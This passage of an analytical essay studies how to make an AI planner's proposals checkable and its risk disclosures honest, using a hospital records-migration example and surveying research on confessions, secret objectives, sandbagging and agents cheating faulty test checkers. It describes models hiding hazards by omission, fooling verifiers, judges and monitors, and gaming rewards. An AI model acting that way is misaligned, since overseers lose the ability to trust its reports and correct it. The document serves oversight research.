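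If the result of the 3 a.m. comparison affected the planner's reward for the proposal, the planner would gain from making promises that are easy to keep. As with a rehearsal, the hospital could instead use the result to stop the move without training the planner on it.

*PlanGuard* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a separate model can judge a whole plan before a robot carries it out. In their example, a robot turns on a burner and then puts napkins beside the stove. Each step looks safe on its own, but together they can start a fire. PlanGuard therefore evaluates all the steps at once, along with an image of the surroundings.

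The team trained it on 13,692 plans that three AI judges had labelled by majority vote. Human experts relabelled a sample of about 1 per cent and agreed with the vote on 96 per cent of those plans. On 1,992 test plans that experts had reviewed, the two-billion-parameter version was right 87 per cent of the time on average, including on kinds of scene, hazard and planner that it hadn't trained on.

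PlanGuard may be less accurate after approval training, because the planners in the study weren't trained to get past it. The accuracy figure also comes from a test in which half the plans were unsafe. If only one plan in twenty were unsafe and PlanGuard still misclassified 13 per cent of both safe and unsafe plans, only about a quarter of the plans it flagged would be unsafe. An overseer could still concentrate on the flagged plans, which would be about a sixth of the total.

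### Filling in the form

A planner can fill in every field of a form without thinking about any of them. Jampani and colleagues' smaller model easily learned the format of the hidden records from examples, getting it right 98 per cent of the time, but jailbreaks still succeeded 31 per cent of the time. A hospital planner could likewise write "restore trial: successful" in every proposal without considering whether it was true.

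A false entry is easier to catch than vague prose, provided that someone checks it. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes an experiment in which reviewers checked drafts that were wrong 30 per cent of the time. When a prompt told them that the error rate was 3 per cent, they looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5 per cent of cases. When the prompt gave the true rate, they looked something up in every review and no wrong figure got through. Reviewers who looked up a line exposing the error always corrected it. The reviewers seem to have been language models, so the rates may not carry over to people, but the pattern is plausible. An overseer who sees a well-filled form may decide that she needn't open the logs.

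The hospital could have a program open the linked record for every plan and compare its date and result with the entry. She would still have to judge whether the trial was realistic, which a program can't easily do.

### Checkers that reward being fooled

When a checker supplies the reward, a model is also rewarded for fooling it. Kirchner and colleagues showed this by training a prover on the verifier's score and not on correctness. They ran each round until fewer than 20 per cent of the prover's answers were right, then trained a new verifier on the results. Later verifiers generally took longer to fool, but a small pilot, which had the same design flaws as the one on sneaky solutions, found no significant improvement in people's accuracy. A planner trained on approval is also rewarded for convincing its checker, but usually no new checkers are trained.

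The full game avoids the problem only because the team knows which answers are correct, and most plans have no answer key. Developers could create one by planting hazards in practice cases, but they would have to hope that the planner also writes checkable plans in real cases. Kirchner and colleagues mention the same hope for subjects without known answers, but they trained on one set of maths problems and didn't test whether the habit transfers to other subjects.

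One of their failures is useful for building such cases. With a different reward that put correctness ahead of convincingness, the helpful and sneaky provers developed visibly different styles. A very small model could tell them apart by surface features, and the team suspects the verifier learned to recognise the style instead of the errors. Likewise, if every planted hazard sits in a badly written plan, an overseer or a checker will learn to reject bad writing.

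The game also produces a model trained to write subtly wrong solutions. A developer who applied the game to plans would have to guard the resulting model, but could also use its realistic faulty plans to train and test checkers.

### What legibility costs

Training a model for legibility can make it worse at its task, an effect Kirchner and colleagues call the legibility tax. Kim and Lee report that Kirchner and colleagues' prover trained in the game solved about 60 per cent of problems, compared with 80 per cent for the one trained on correctness alone. Judging by Kim and Lee's translator, most of this loss may be avoidable when the solution already exists and only needs a better explanation.

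A translator doesn't help when the overseer couldn't follow the plan however well someone explained it. Christiano gives the example of an AI system that wants to design a particle accelerator in a certain way and justifies it with a physics argument that nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see whether the results are good, or refuse because they don't understand it and permanently give up a large range of things the AI could do. MONA involves the same loss because it limits the agent to strategies that its overseers can recognise as good. Christiano also stresses that developers who insist on understanding every plan may lose out to competitors who don't.

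How much a refusal costs depends on the stakes. Suppose an inscrutable plan brings a benefit B if it is sound and a harm H if it isn't, and the overseer thinks it is sound with probability p. Approving it is worthwhile on average only if pB > (1 − p)H, or

p > H/(B + H).

Suppose a clever method of moving the records tonight would gain the hospital 1 unit, and an irreversible failure would lose it 100. Approving the plan is then worthwhile only if p, the probability that it works, exceeds 99 per cent. An overseer would rarely be that sure of a plan she couldn't follow, and refusing it forgoes only 1 unit. For a cheap experiment that staff can easily reverse, the harm H might equal the benefit B, so slightly better than even odds would be enough. Requiring legible plans is therefore easiest to defend when the possible harms are large and irreversible. Plans with both huge benefits and huge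 possible harms remain hard cases, and Christiano's accelerator might be one of them.

An overseer may not need to understand why a plan works to check that it is safe. An engineer might not follow the reasoning behind a new way of copying records, but she can check that the old system stays untouched until the copy passes its tests. This depends on being able to limit the damage without understanding the whole plan, which may not be possible if the dangerous part is the one she can't follow.

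### Testing whether plans are legible

A test of legibility should include faulty plans written to look good. Ordinary mistakes are too easy to catch, because a planner trained on approval will keep the faults that overseers miss. The faulty plans should match the sound ones in length, layout and tone, and some sound plans should be awkwardly written.

The judges need a time limit close to the one they would have at work, and they shouldn't have taken part in the training, because a planner trained against one small model might write plans that suit only that model's habits. The test should report how many sound plans and how many faulty plans the judges approved. Suppose judges approve 70 of 100 sound plans and 40 of 100 faulty ones before training, and 90 and 60 afterwards. Approval has risen by 20 points for both kinds, but accuracy is still 65 per cent, and 50 per cent more faulty plans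 get through.

Asking judges whether plans seem clear or helpful doesn't show how well they can check them. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review AI plans for writing tasks. Some answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, some considered how the result would change if a key step changed, some did both, and some did neither. The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance on the AI the most, without increasing mental effort. But participants thought the exercise about changing a step was more helpful.

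Surveys of people's opinions can also miss a real improvement. In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025), explanations made people more accurate at evaluating a language model's plans but barely changed how much they trusted the planner.

A test in which half the plans are faulty probably overstates how well judges would catch faults in practice. People searching for rare things tend to miss more of them. *Counting the Bandages* cites this effect but couldn't measure it. Hospitals presumably receive far more sound plans than dangerous ones, so some test sessions should contain very few faults. The test still needs many faulty plans in total, so judges have to check a large number of plans. As a rule of thumb, it takes about 3/q faulty plans without a miss to show that a judge's miss rate is below q. To support a claim that she misses fewer than 4.5 per cent, a judge would have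 to catch all of 67 faulty plans.

Omissions need their own test design. Chen and colleagues built their robot tasks in pairs that differed only in the instruction or only in the surroundings. A hospital could similarly give its head of IT pairs of cases with identical proposals. In one case the linked log would show a successful restore, and in the other it would be blank. If she reads only the proposals, she will judge exactly half the cases correctly, however well the planner writes.

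## Giving credit for the risks a plan discloses

The head of IT can't find in a proposal what the planner left out of it, so a developer could reward the planner for stating the real risks of its own plans. This reward is disclosure credit, and there are at least three ways to pay it:

- Added credit: the planner earns a bonus on top of its approval reward whenever its proposal states a risk.
- A separate report: after the plan, the planner writes a report on it, which a grader scores only for honesty. Nothing in the report lowers the plan's reward.
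- Confirmed credit: the planner earns a bonus only if someone checks the stated risk and finds it real, and the overseer didn't already know about it.

### How large an added credit can be

In the disclosure example, the planner earns 0.72 on average by staying silent about a hazard and 0.3 by disclosing it. If the credit added for disclosure is below 0.42, the planner still does better by staying silent.

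Now suppose the planner could remove the hazard but would lose 0.1 by doing so. A plan with no hazard passes nine times in ten, so removal is worth 0.8, and even with no credit the planner would prefer it to leaving the hazard in and not mentioning it. Keeping the hazard and reporting it is worth 0.3 plus the credit, which exceeds 0.8 once the credit is above 0.5. If the credit is between 0.42 and 0.5, the planner removes the hazards it can remove at a small loss and reports the others. Above 0.5, it keeps hazards that it would have removed if there were no credit. Above 0.6, it gains by adding a hazard to a safe plan and reporting it, since that earns more than the safe plan's 0.9.

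More generally, keep s (the chance of finding a hidden hazard), q (the pass rate when she sees no hazard) and d (the pass rate of candid plans) from the disclosure example, and let k be the cost of removing the hazard. The credit c then has to satisfy

q(1 − s) − d < c < q − k − d.

The window is qs − k wide, so it exists only if her scrutiny hurts a plan that leaves out the hazard more than the repair would. With q = 0.9 and k = 0.1, she has to find more than one in nine hidden hazards.

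| Chance of finding the hazard | Credit needed for disclosure | Credit at which repairs stop paying |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | above 0.555 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | above 0.51 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | above 0.42 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | above 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | above 0.06 | 0.5 |

In the first two rows, no amount of credit achieves both aims. The same is true of the hospital's invented ratings of 8 for the silent version, 7 for the cautious one and 5 for the candid one. The candid version must gain more than 3 points to overtake the silent version, but fewer than 2 to stay behind the cautious one. Credit alone can't lead this planner to the cautious plan, because the silent version already has a higher rating. The head of IT has to lower the silent version's rating first, by checking the test records more often.

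A flat credit also rewards trivial disclosures. Suppose a remark that the ward printers may need restarting lowers the planner's approval by 0.05. With a credit of 0.5, the planner gains 0.45 by including it and can add ten more like it, which makes the untested restore harder to notice. Cutting the credit doesn't help, because any flat amount above 0.42 is still too much for the remark about printers.

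A developer could instead give back part of the approval that a plan loses with each disclosure. Disclosing the untested restore lowers approval by 0.6, so giving back 75 per cent of the loss brings the candid plan to 0.75, which is more than it would get by staying silent about the risk and less than it would get by removing it. The printer remark would still lower the plan's approval, so the planner leaves it out. A planner also can't gain approval by planting hazards to disclose, because it never recovers the whole loss. To measure the loss from a warning, a second grader would have to rate the plan without it, which takes little extra work if the graders are models.

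The refund is better at getting the planner to disclose well-known hazards than ones the overseer is unlikely to find. If she would find only one in twenty, the refund has to exceed 92.5 per cent before the planner does better by disclosing. With a refund that large, the planner would rather report a hazard than make a repair that lowers its reward by 0.1.

### A report that doesn't count against the plan

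If the planner discloses the hazard in a separate report, it loses nothing by admitting it. It still earns 0.72 on average for a plan that doesn't mention the hazard, plus whatever the report earns. An honest report with no hazards to list can score as well as one that lists several, so the planner has no reason to leave a hazard in its plan or add one. The developer therefore doesn't have to keep the credit for disclosure within a particular range.

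However, the proposal itself does not mention the risks, because training still favours leaving them out. Someone has to read the report and act on it before the move, without letting it affect the rating used to train the planner.

Adding a risks field to the proposal is not enough to create a separate channel. Rocchia (2026), in *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied*, tested a record with a section that either lists open items or expressly declares that there are none. Rocchia, who designed the record format, wanted to learn whether it would change the prose or disclose something the prose left out. In the test scenario, an agent's log shows a query whose results never came back, so a faithful report would have to say that the answer isn't available yet. The record repeated what the prose said, though the test involved no training.

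Graders may also find an admitted risk easier to verify than a claim that the plan has no risks. If so, a planner would score higher on its reports when its plans have risks to admit. The developer can keep this from influencing the plans by using the report's score to train only the report, as MONA would.

### Credit for risks that are real and new

To give confirmed credit, the head of IT could write down the hazards she can think of before she reads the planner's list, then credit the planner only for additional hazards that someone verifies. The planner would then get no credit for inventing a hazard or for giving an obvious warning, such as that hardware can fail.

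The amounts have to rise because the planner sometimes discloses a hazard that she has already listed, which earns no credit. If she would have found the untested restore one time in five, disclosing it earns the credit only four times in five. The credit then has to be above 0.525 for the planner to disclose the risk, and below 0.625 for repairs to remain worthwhile. It still has to vary with the seriousness of the risk, because the remark about printers may well be true and new to her.

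Credit for a disclosed risk should depend on someone confirming that the stated fact is true, not on the failure happening. When a plan warns that nobody has tested the restore, staff can check that tonight. If credit depended on the restore failing, a true warning would earn none on the nineteen nights in twenty when the move goes smoothly.

Confirming that a disclosed hazard is real doesn't stop a planner from creating hazards to disclose. A hazard the planner wrote into the plan would pass that check, and the planner can choose one that the overseer is unlikely to think of. The hospital could give credit only for hazards that its records show existed before the proposal, as the untested restore did. A planner could still choose a risky method over a safe one to have something to report, so the credit has to be worth less than choosing the safe method.

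Giving credit for risks that are new to the overseer also means that a planner earns more credit when she knows less. If training rewarded a proposal for its effect on later ones, the planner might gain by keeping her uninformed. MONA would remove that incentive.

### What models have learned to admit

Several teams have trained models to report on their own behavior, mostly after the fact. The method closest to the separate report is in OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), which calls such a report a confession. After answering a user, the model receives a request to list the instructions its answer should have followed, judge whether it followed each one, and name any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores this report for honesty. The score never affects the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated keeps the reward it got by cheating.

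OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and then failed to admit it in 4.4 per cent of cases. The failure rate would be higher if it were calculated only from the cases where the model broke its instructions. Most of the missed admissions came from confusion, for example because the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its error.

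In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared a model's reports from before and after a newer training run. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well, but when it had misbehaved, the trained model was more likely to name the instruction it had broken. The trained model seemed to do worse on a test of sandbagging (underperforming on purpose). In most of those cases it admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to avoid a rule against deploying high scorers. The tests gave the model reasons to misbehave but less obvious reasons to lie about it afterwards, so some of the improvement may come from more thorough reports rather than greater honesty.

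Other researchers tested models that did have a reason to lie. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short dialogues. In each one, the model answered a school-level question, wrongly in half of the dialogues, and then said truthfully whether its answer was right. Next, they gave the model long tasks with an objective they told it to keep confidential, such as booking only American Airlines flights even though they cost far more.

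The original model always denied having a secret objective when asked directly. The fine-tuned model nearly always admitted it, and made false admissions in at most 1 per cent of cases. Further questions recovered between 28 and 100 per cent of the details, depending on the task. The fine-tuned model admitted to having the objective whether or not it had achieved it, so its admissions are closer to disclosing an intention than OpenAI's confessions are. But it pursued the objective and got past a monitor about as often as the original model did.

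*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) comes closest to asking a model about its future behaviour. It adds a separate role, the observer, to the open model Qwen3.6-27B. The observer answers questions about what the assistant, the role that talks to users, has done or is about to do, and training rewards answers that match the assistant's actual behaviour. On five tests, the observer's average score was 0.907. The score is the chance of rating a random case of misbehaviour above a random innocent one, so guessing gives 0.5. Training the assistant itself in the same way gave 0.877, and questioning the untrained assistant gave 0.776. Some of the tests were small, and one had only 40 cases.

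One intervention did change the main behaviour without any training. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, gave eight leading models programming problems whose automatic checkers were faulty. Agents cheated in 15.0 per cent of runs when they had a tool for reporting defects to an independent authority, 9.7 per cent when they had a written policy against cheating, and 5.3 per cent when they had both, compared with 23.6 per cent when they had neither. They solved about as many problems with these measures as without them.

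The agents' reports identified a real defect 99.4 per cent of the time, compared with 85.8 per cent for concerns a monitor found in their reasoning. However, Gemini 3.5 Flash cheated more with the tool alone than with neither. All the problems came from a set of nine, so the exact rates may not apply to other work.

| Work | What the model disclosed | Check on the disclosure | Effect on the main behaviour |
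|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Broken instructions and shortcuts in its last answer | A reward model, without an answer key | Confessions reveal misbehaviour but don't prevent it |
| Li and colleagues | A secret objective from its instructions | The team had written the objective | No significant change in pursuing it |
| *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* | What the assistant had done or would do | The assistant's actual answers | The assistant drifted somewhat and became easier to monitor |
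| Gomez | Defects in the task, before submitting | A list of known defects | Cheating fell from 23.6 to 5.3 per cent |

None of these experiments trained a planner to state the risks of a plan before anyone carried it out. Gomez comes closest in timing, since the agent reports the fault while it can still choose what to do. Gomez also describes a proposal to train this behavior. After OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test in 2026, OpenAI proposed graders that reward agents for identifying broken tasks and stopping safely. That would be close to confirmed credit, though for faults the agent found rather than made.

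### Risks the planner doesn't know about

A planner can't disclose a risk that it doesn't represent. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method works only if the model can put its objective into words, and most of OpenAI's missed confessions had a similar cause.

Models often have the information they need to disclose their own misconduct. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), a criminological study of cheating by coding agents, the agent's reasoning identified the conflict between the test and the specification in 454 of 467 cheating episodes. What the agents then told the user varied widely by model, so a reward for candour could improve disclosure of this kind of misconduct. Such a reward may not help with a hazard in the hospital's systems, because the planner may never have opened the file that reveals it.

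Rewarding correct disclosures could even weaken the habit the developer wants. Li and colleagues built a second training set from hard questions that the model consistently got wrong. Training the model to make admissions that were true but contradicted its beliefs removed most of the wider honesty, while training it to make admissions that matched its false beliefs brought much of it back. Confirmed credit rewards disclosures for being true, so it may train honesty properly only when the planner already knows the truth. Practice cases with the hazard planted in the planner's files meet that condition.

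Barak and colleagues also note that a model may confess honestly when answering the questions people ask, but not disclose what they didn't know to ask about. An observer that answers any question helps only partly, since someone still has to think of the question. Credit for disclosure doesn't help with hazards that neither the planner nor the overseer has considered, so for those the hospital needs a rehearsal or an independent critic.

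### Fooling the honesty grader

A planner that can mislead the overseer about a plan may also be able to mislead the grader of its report. Barak and colleagues argue that an honest report can still earn more reward. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of solving a programming task and a 50 per cent chance of fooling its grader with a cheat, so cheating has the higher expected reward. If the confession grader is also fooled half the time, admitting the cheat earns more reward than hiding it as long as that grader accepts a true admission more than half the time. It probably will, since the model can show exactly how it cheated.

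OpenAI tested this by using the same weak judge to score both the answers and the confessions. One task was to write a letter in sentences of alternately 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting words, and the model learned to write "(12)" after sentences that weren't 12 words long. Its answers fooled the judge more and more often, but its confessions became more accurate, and by the end they disclosed nearly every failure.

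This is good evidence for mistakes that are easy to point to. Barak and colleagues hypothesise that telling the truth is easier than constructing an elaborate lie, but leaving out the restore takes no such effort. Suppose the grader accepts 95 per cent of reports that admit the problem and link to the blank log. A report that lists no hazards passes unless the grader searches the records and finds that log. If the grader finds it one time in five, the omission passes 80 per cent of the time, so disclosure is more likely to be accepted. If the grader finds it only one time in fifty, the omission passes 98 per cent of the time, which is better than disclosure does.

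Detecting lies doesn't close this gap. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has pointed out that a lie detector scores only assertions, and a model can conceal a great deal without asserting anything false. The silent version of the hospital's plan contains no false statement. *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025) found that training against a detector reduces deception when the detector catches most lies, when training uses previously collected answers, and when a strong penalty keeps the model near its original behaviour. Under other conditions, it can teach the model to evade the detector.

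A more promising approach is to grade the report against a record that the planner can't edit. In the pilot for *Truthgate* (2026), the computer hosting a coding agent logged every file change and reran the original tests, and a judge compared the agent's report with this record. The agent never hid a failure in 36 impossible tasks. The pilot tested only one small model, with one visible contradiction per task, and with so few runs the true rate of hidden failures could be as high as 8 per cent. At the hospital, a program that checks linked records would also have to read the restore log when a plan's report doesn't mention it.

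Graders should also check for false admissions, because an overseer who investigates hazards that don't exist has less time for real ones. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, trained a small add-on that makes a model describe its own hidden behaviour. It detected all seven behaviours they tested, while an earlier method in some cases consistently reported the wrong ones.

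### Approving a plan because it was candid

A head of IT who sees a frank list of risks may trust the planner more and approve the plan without dealing with the risks. Suppose her approval rate for candid plans rises from 0.3 to 0.6. The planner then needs a credit of only 0.12, but twice as many hazardous plans go ahead. That is still fewer than the 72 per cent that go ahead when the planner hides the hazard.

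In this example, the reward for approval equals the chance that the plan runs. So if the planner prefers disclosure without any credit or penalty, the overseer must be approving plans with known hazards more often than plans with hidden ones. That may be reasonable if knowing about the hazard lets her prepare for it, for instance by keeping extra staff on the wards. If she makes no such preparations, the hospital is safer when the planner doesn't disclose the hazard.

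The developer can avoid making this worse by using the credit only to train the planner, so that the hospital chooses among plans by their ratings alone. If a credit of 3.5 were added to the candid version's rating of 5 and the hospital ran the highest-scoring plan, it would run the candid version tonight instead of the cautious one. None of the experiments on self-reports gave the disclosures to a person who had to decide whether to approve a plan, so the size of this effect is unknown.

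### Teaching the planner to make mistakes

Giving credit for disclosed risks may teach a planner to add hazards to its plans, as the calculation for credits above 0.6 suggests. A related effect appeared in the experiments, though it came from the training examples rather than a reward. Li and colleagues' method trains the model to give wrong answers so that it has something to admit. In 2026, Chaurasia, Tan and Li tested models trained this way on factual questions that the original model could answer. Their version got 48 per cent wrong, against 9 per cent for the original model.

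Chaurasia and colleagues then tried training on mistakes the model already made. Errors fell to 11 per cent, but the honesty carried over much less well to new situations. When a prompt told the models to argue for a wrong answer and conceal the mistake, this version confessed hardly more often after wrong answers than after right ones, about the same as the untrained model. The researchers regard this result as negative and couldn't explain it. They used a single base model, mostly with one training run for each version.

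Hazards in practice cases should therefore come from the hospital's files, and a developer shouldn't train the planner to write faulty plans. A stricter safeguard is to keep the reporter in separate weights. *Split Personality Training* (2026) stores an honest persona in an adapter, a small set of added weights, and switches the adapter off while the model does its main work, so training the reporter can't change the planner.

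The evidence on whether separate reporters are more honest is mixed. In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found that general honesty training raised the share of honest answers from 27 to 52 per cent across five settings, and to 65 per cent with suitable prompts. Separate honest personalities did worse than this simpler training. The observer in *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight*, by contrast, did better than an assistant trained to report on itself. The tasks differed, and some of the tests are hard to interpret because, as Cooney, Africa and Irving showed in *Did you lie?*, models trained to lie often don't verifiably hold the belief they are supposed to be denying.

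### An adviser who hears the risks and a judge who approves

In the friendly-board model, a chief executive always confides in advisers who can't overrule him. Disclosure credit makes up for the approval a planner loses by being candid about risks. If the planner instead disclosed risks to advisers who had no say in approving its plan, it would lose no approval by being candid, and the developer wouldn't need to offer credit or work out the right amount.

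The hospital could treat the report like the planner's working notes. A model grader would act as the judge, reading only the proposal and giving the rating that trains the planner. The head of IT would act as the adviser, reading both documents, and could block the move. If she has to do both jobs, she can submit her rating before she opens the report, although she may remember the report when she rates the next plan.

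Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 plans in 100 contain a hazard the planner can't remove, and that the judge passes 72 per cent of those 40, or about 29. If nine in ten of the hazards appear in the reports and the adviser blocks every plan with a reported hazard, about three hazardous plans run, with hazards nobody knows about. If added credit for disclosure instead gets every hazard disclosed, the judge passes 30 per cent of the 40, so twelve run, but she knows about the hazard in each.

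The separation is wasteful because the planner still earns reward for about 26 plans that the adviser has to block. Lowering the reward for plans whose reports admit a hazard would correct this, but it would also bring back the penalty for candour. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* recommends against using the observer's reports to train the assistant because the assistant could learn to evade the observer.

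The adviser can safely pass on some of what she learns. Once a month she might tell the judge which kinds of hazard have turned up, without saying which plans contained them, and suggest opening the restore log for every database move. The judge then finds more hazards in the hospital's records, whether or not the planner mentions them. In the disclosure example, a planner does better by removing a hazard than by hiding it whenever the loss from the repair is less than qs. Raising q, the judge's chance of finding the hazard, from 0.2 to 0.6 raises that limit from 0.18 to 0.54.

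All of this assumes the planner doesn't care whether its plan runs. A planner that does care would lose something each time the adviser blocked a plan, so it would have the same reason as the chief executive to say less. Li and colleagues' models admitted their hidden objectives despite instructions to conceal them, which is mildly encouraging. But the team concedes that an instruction in a prompt may be a weak incentive, and that it could be harder to get a model to admit objectives it acquired in training.
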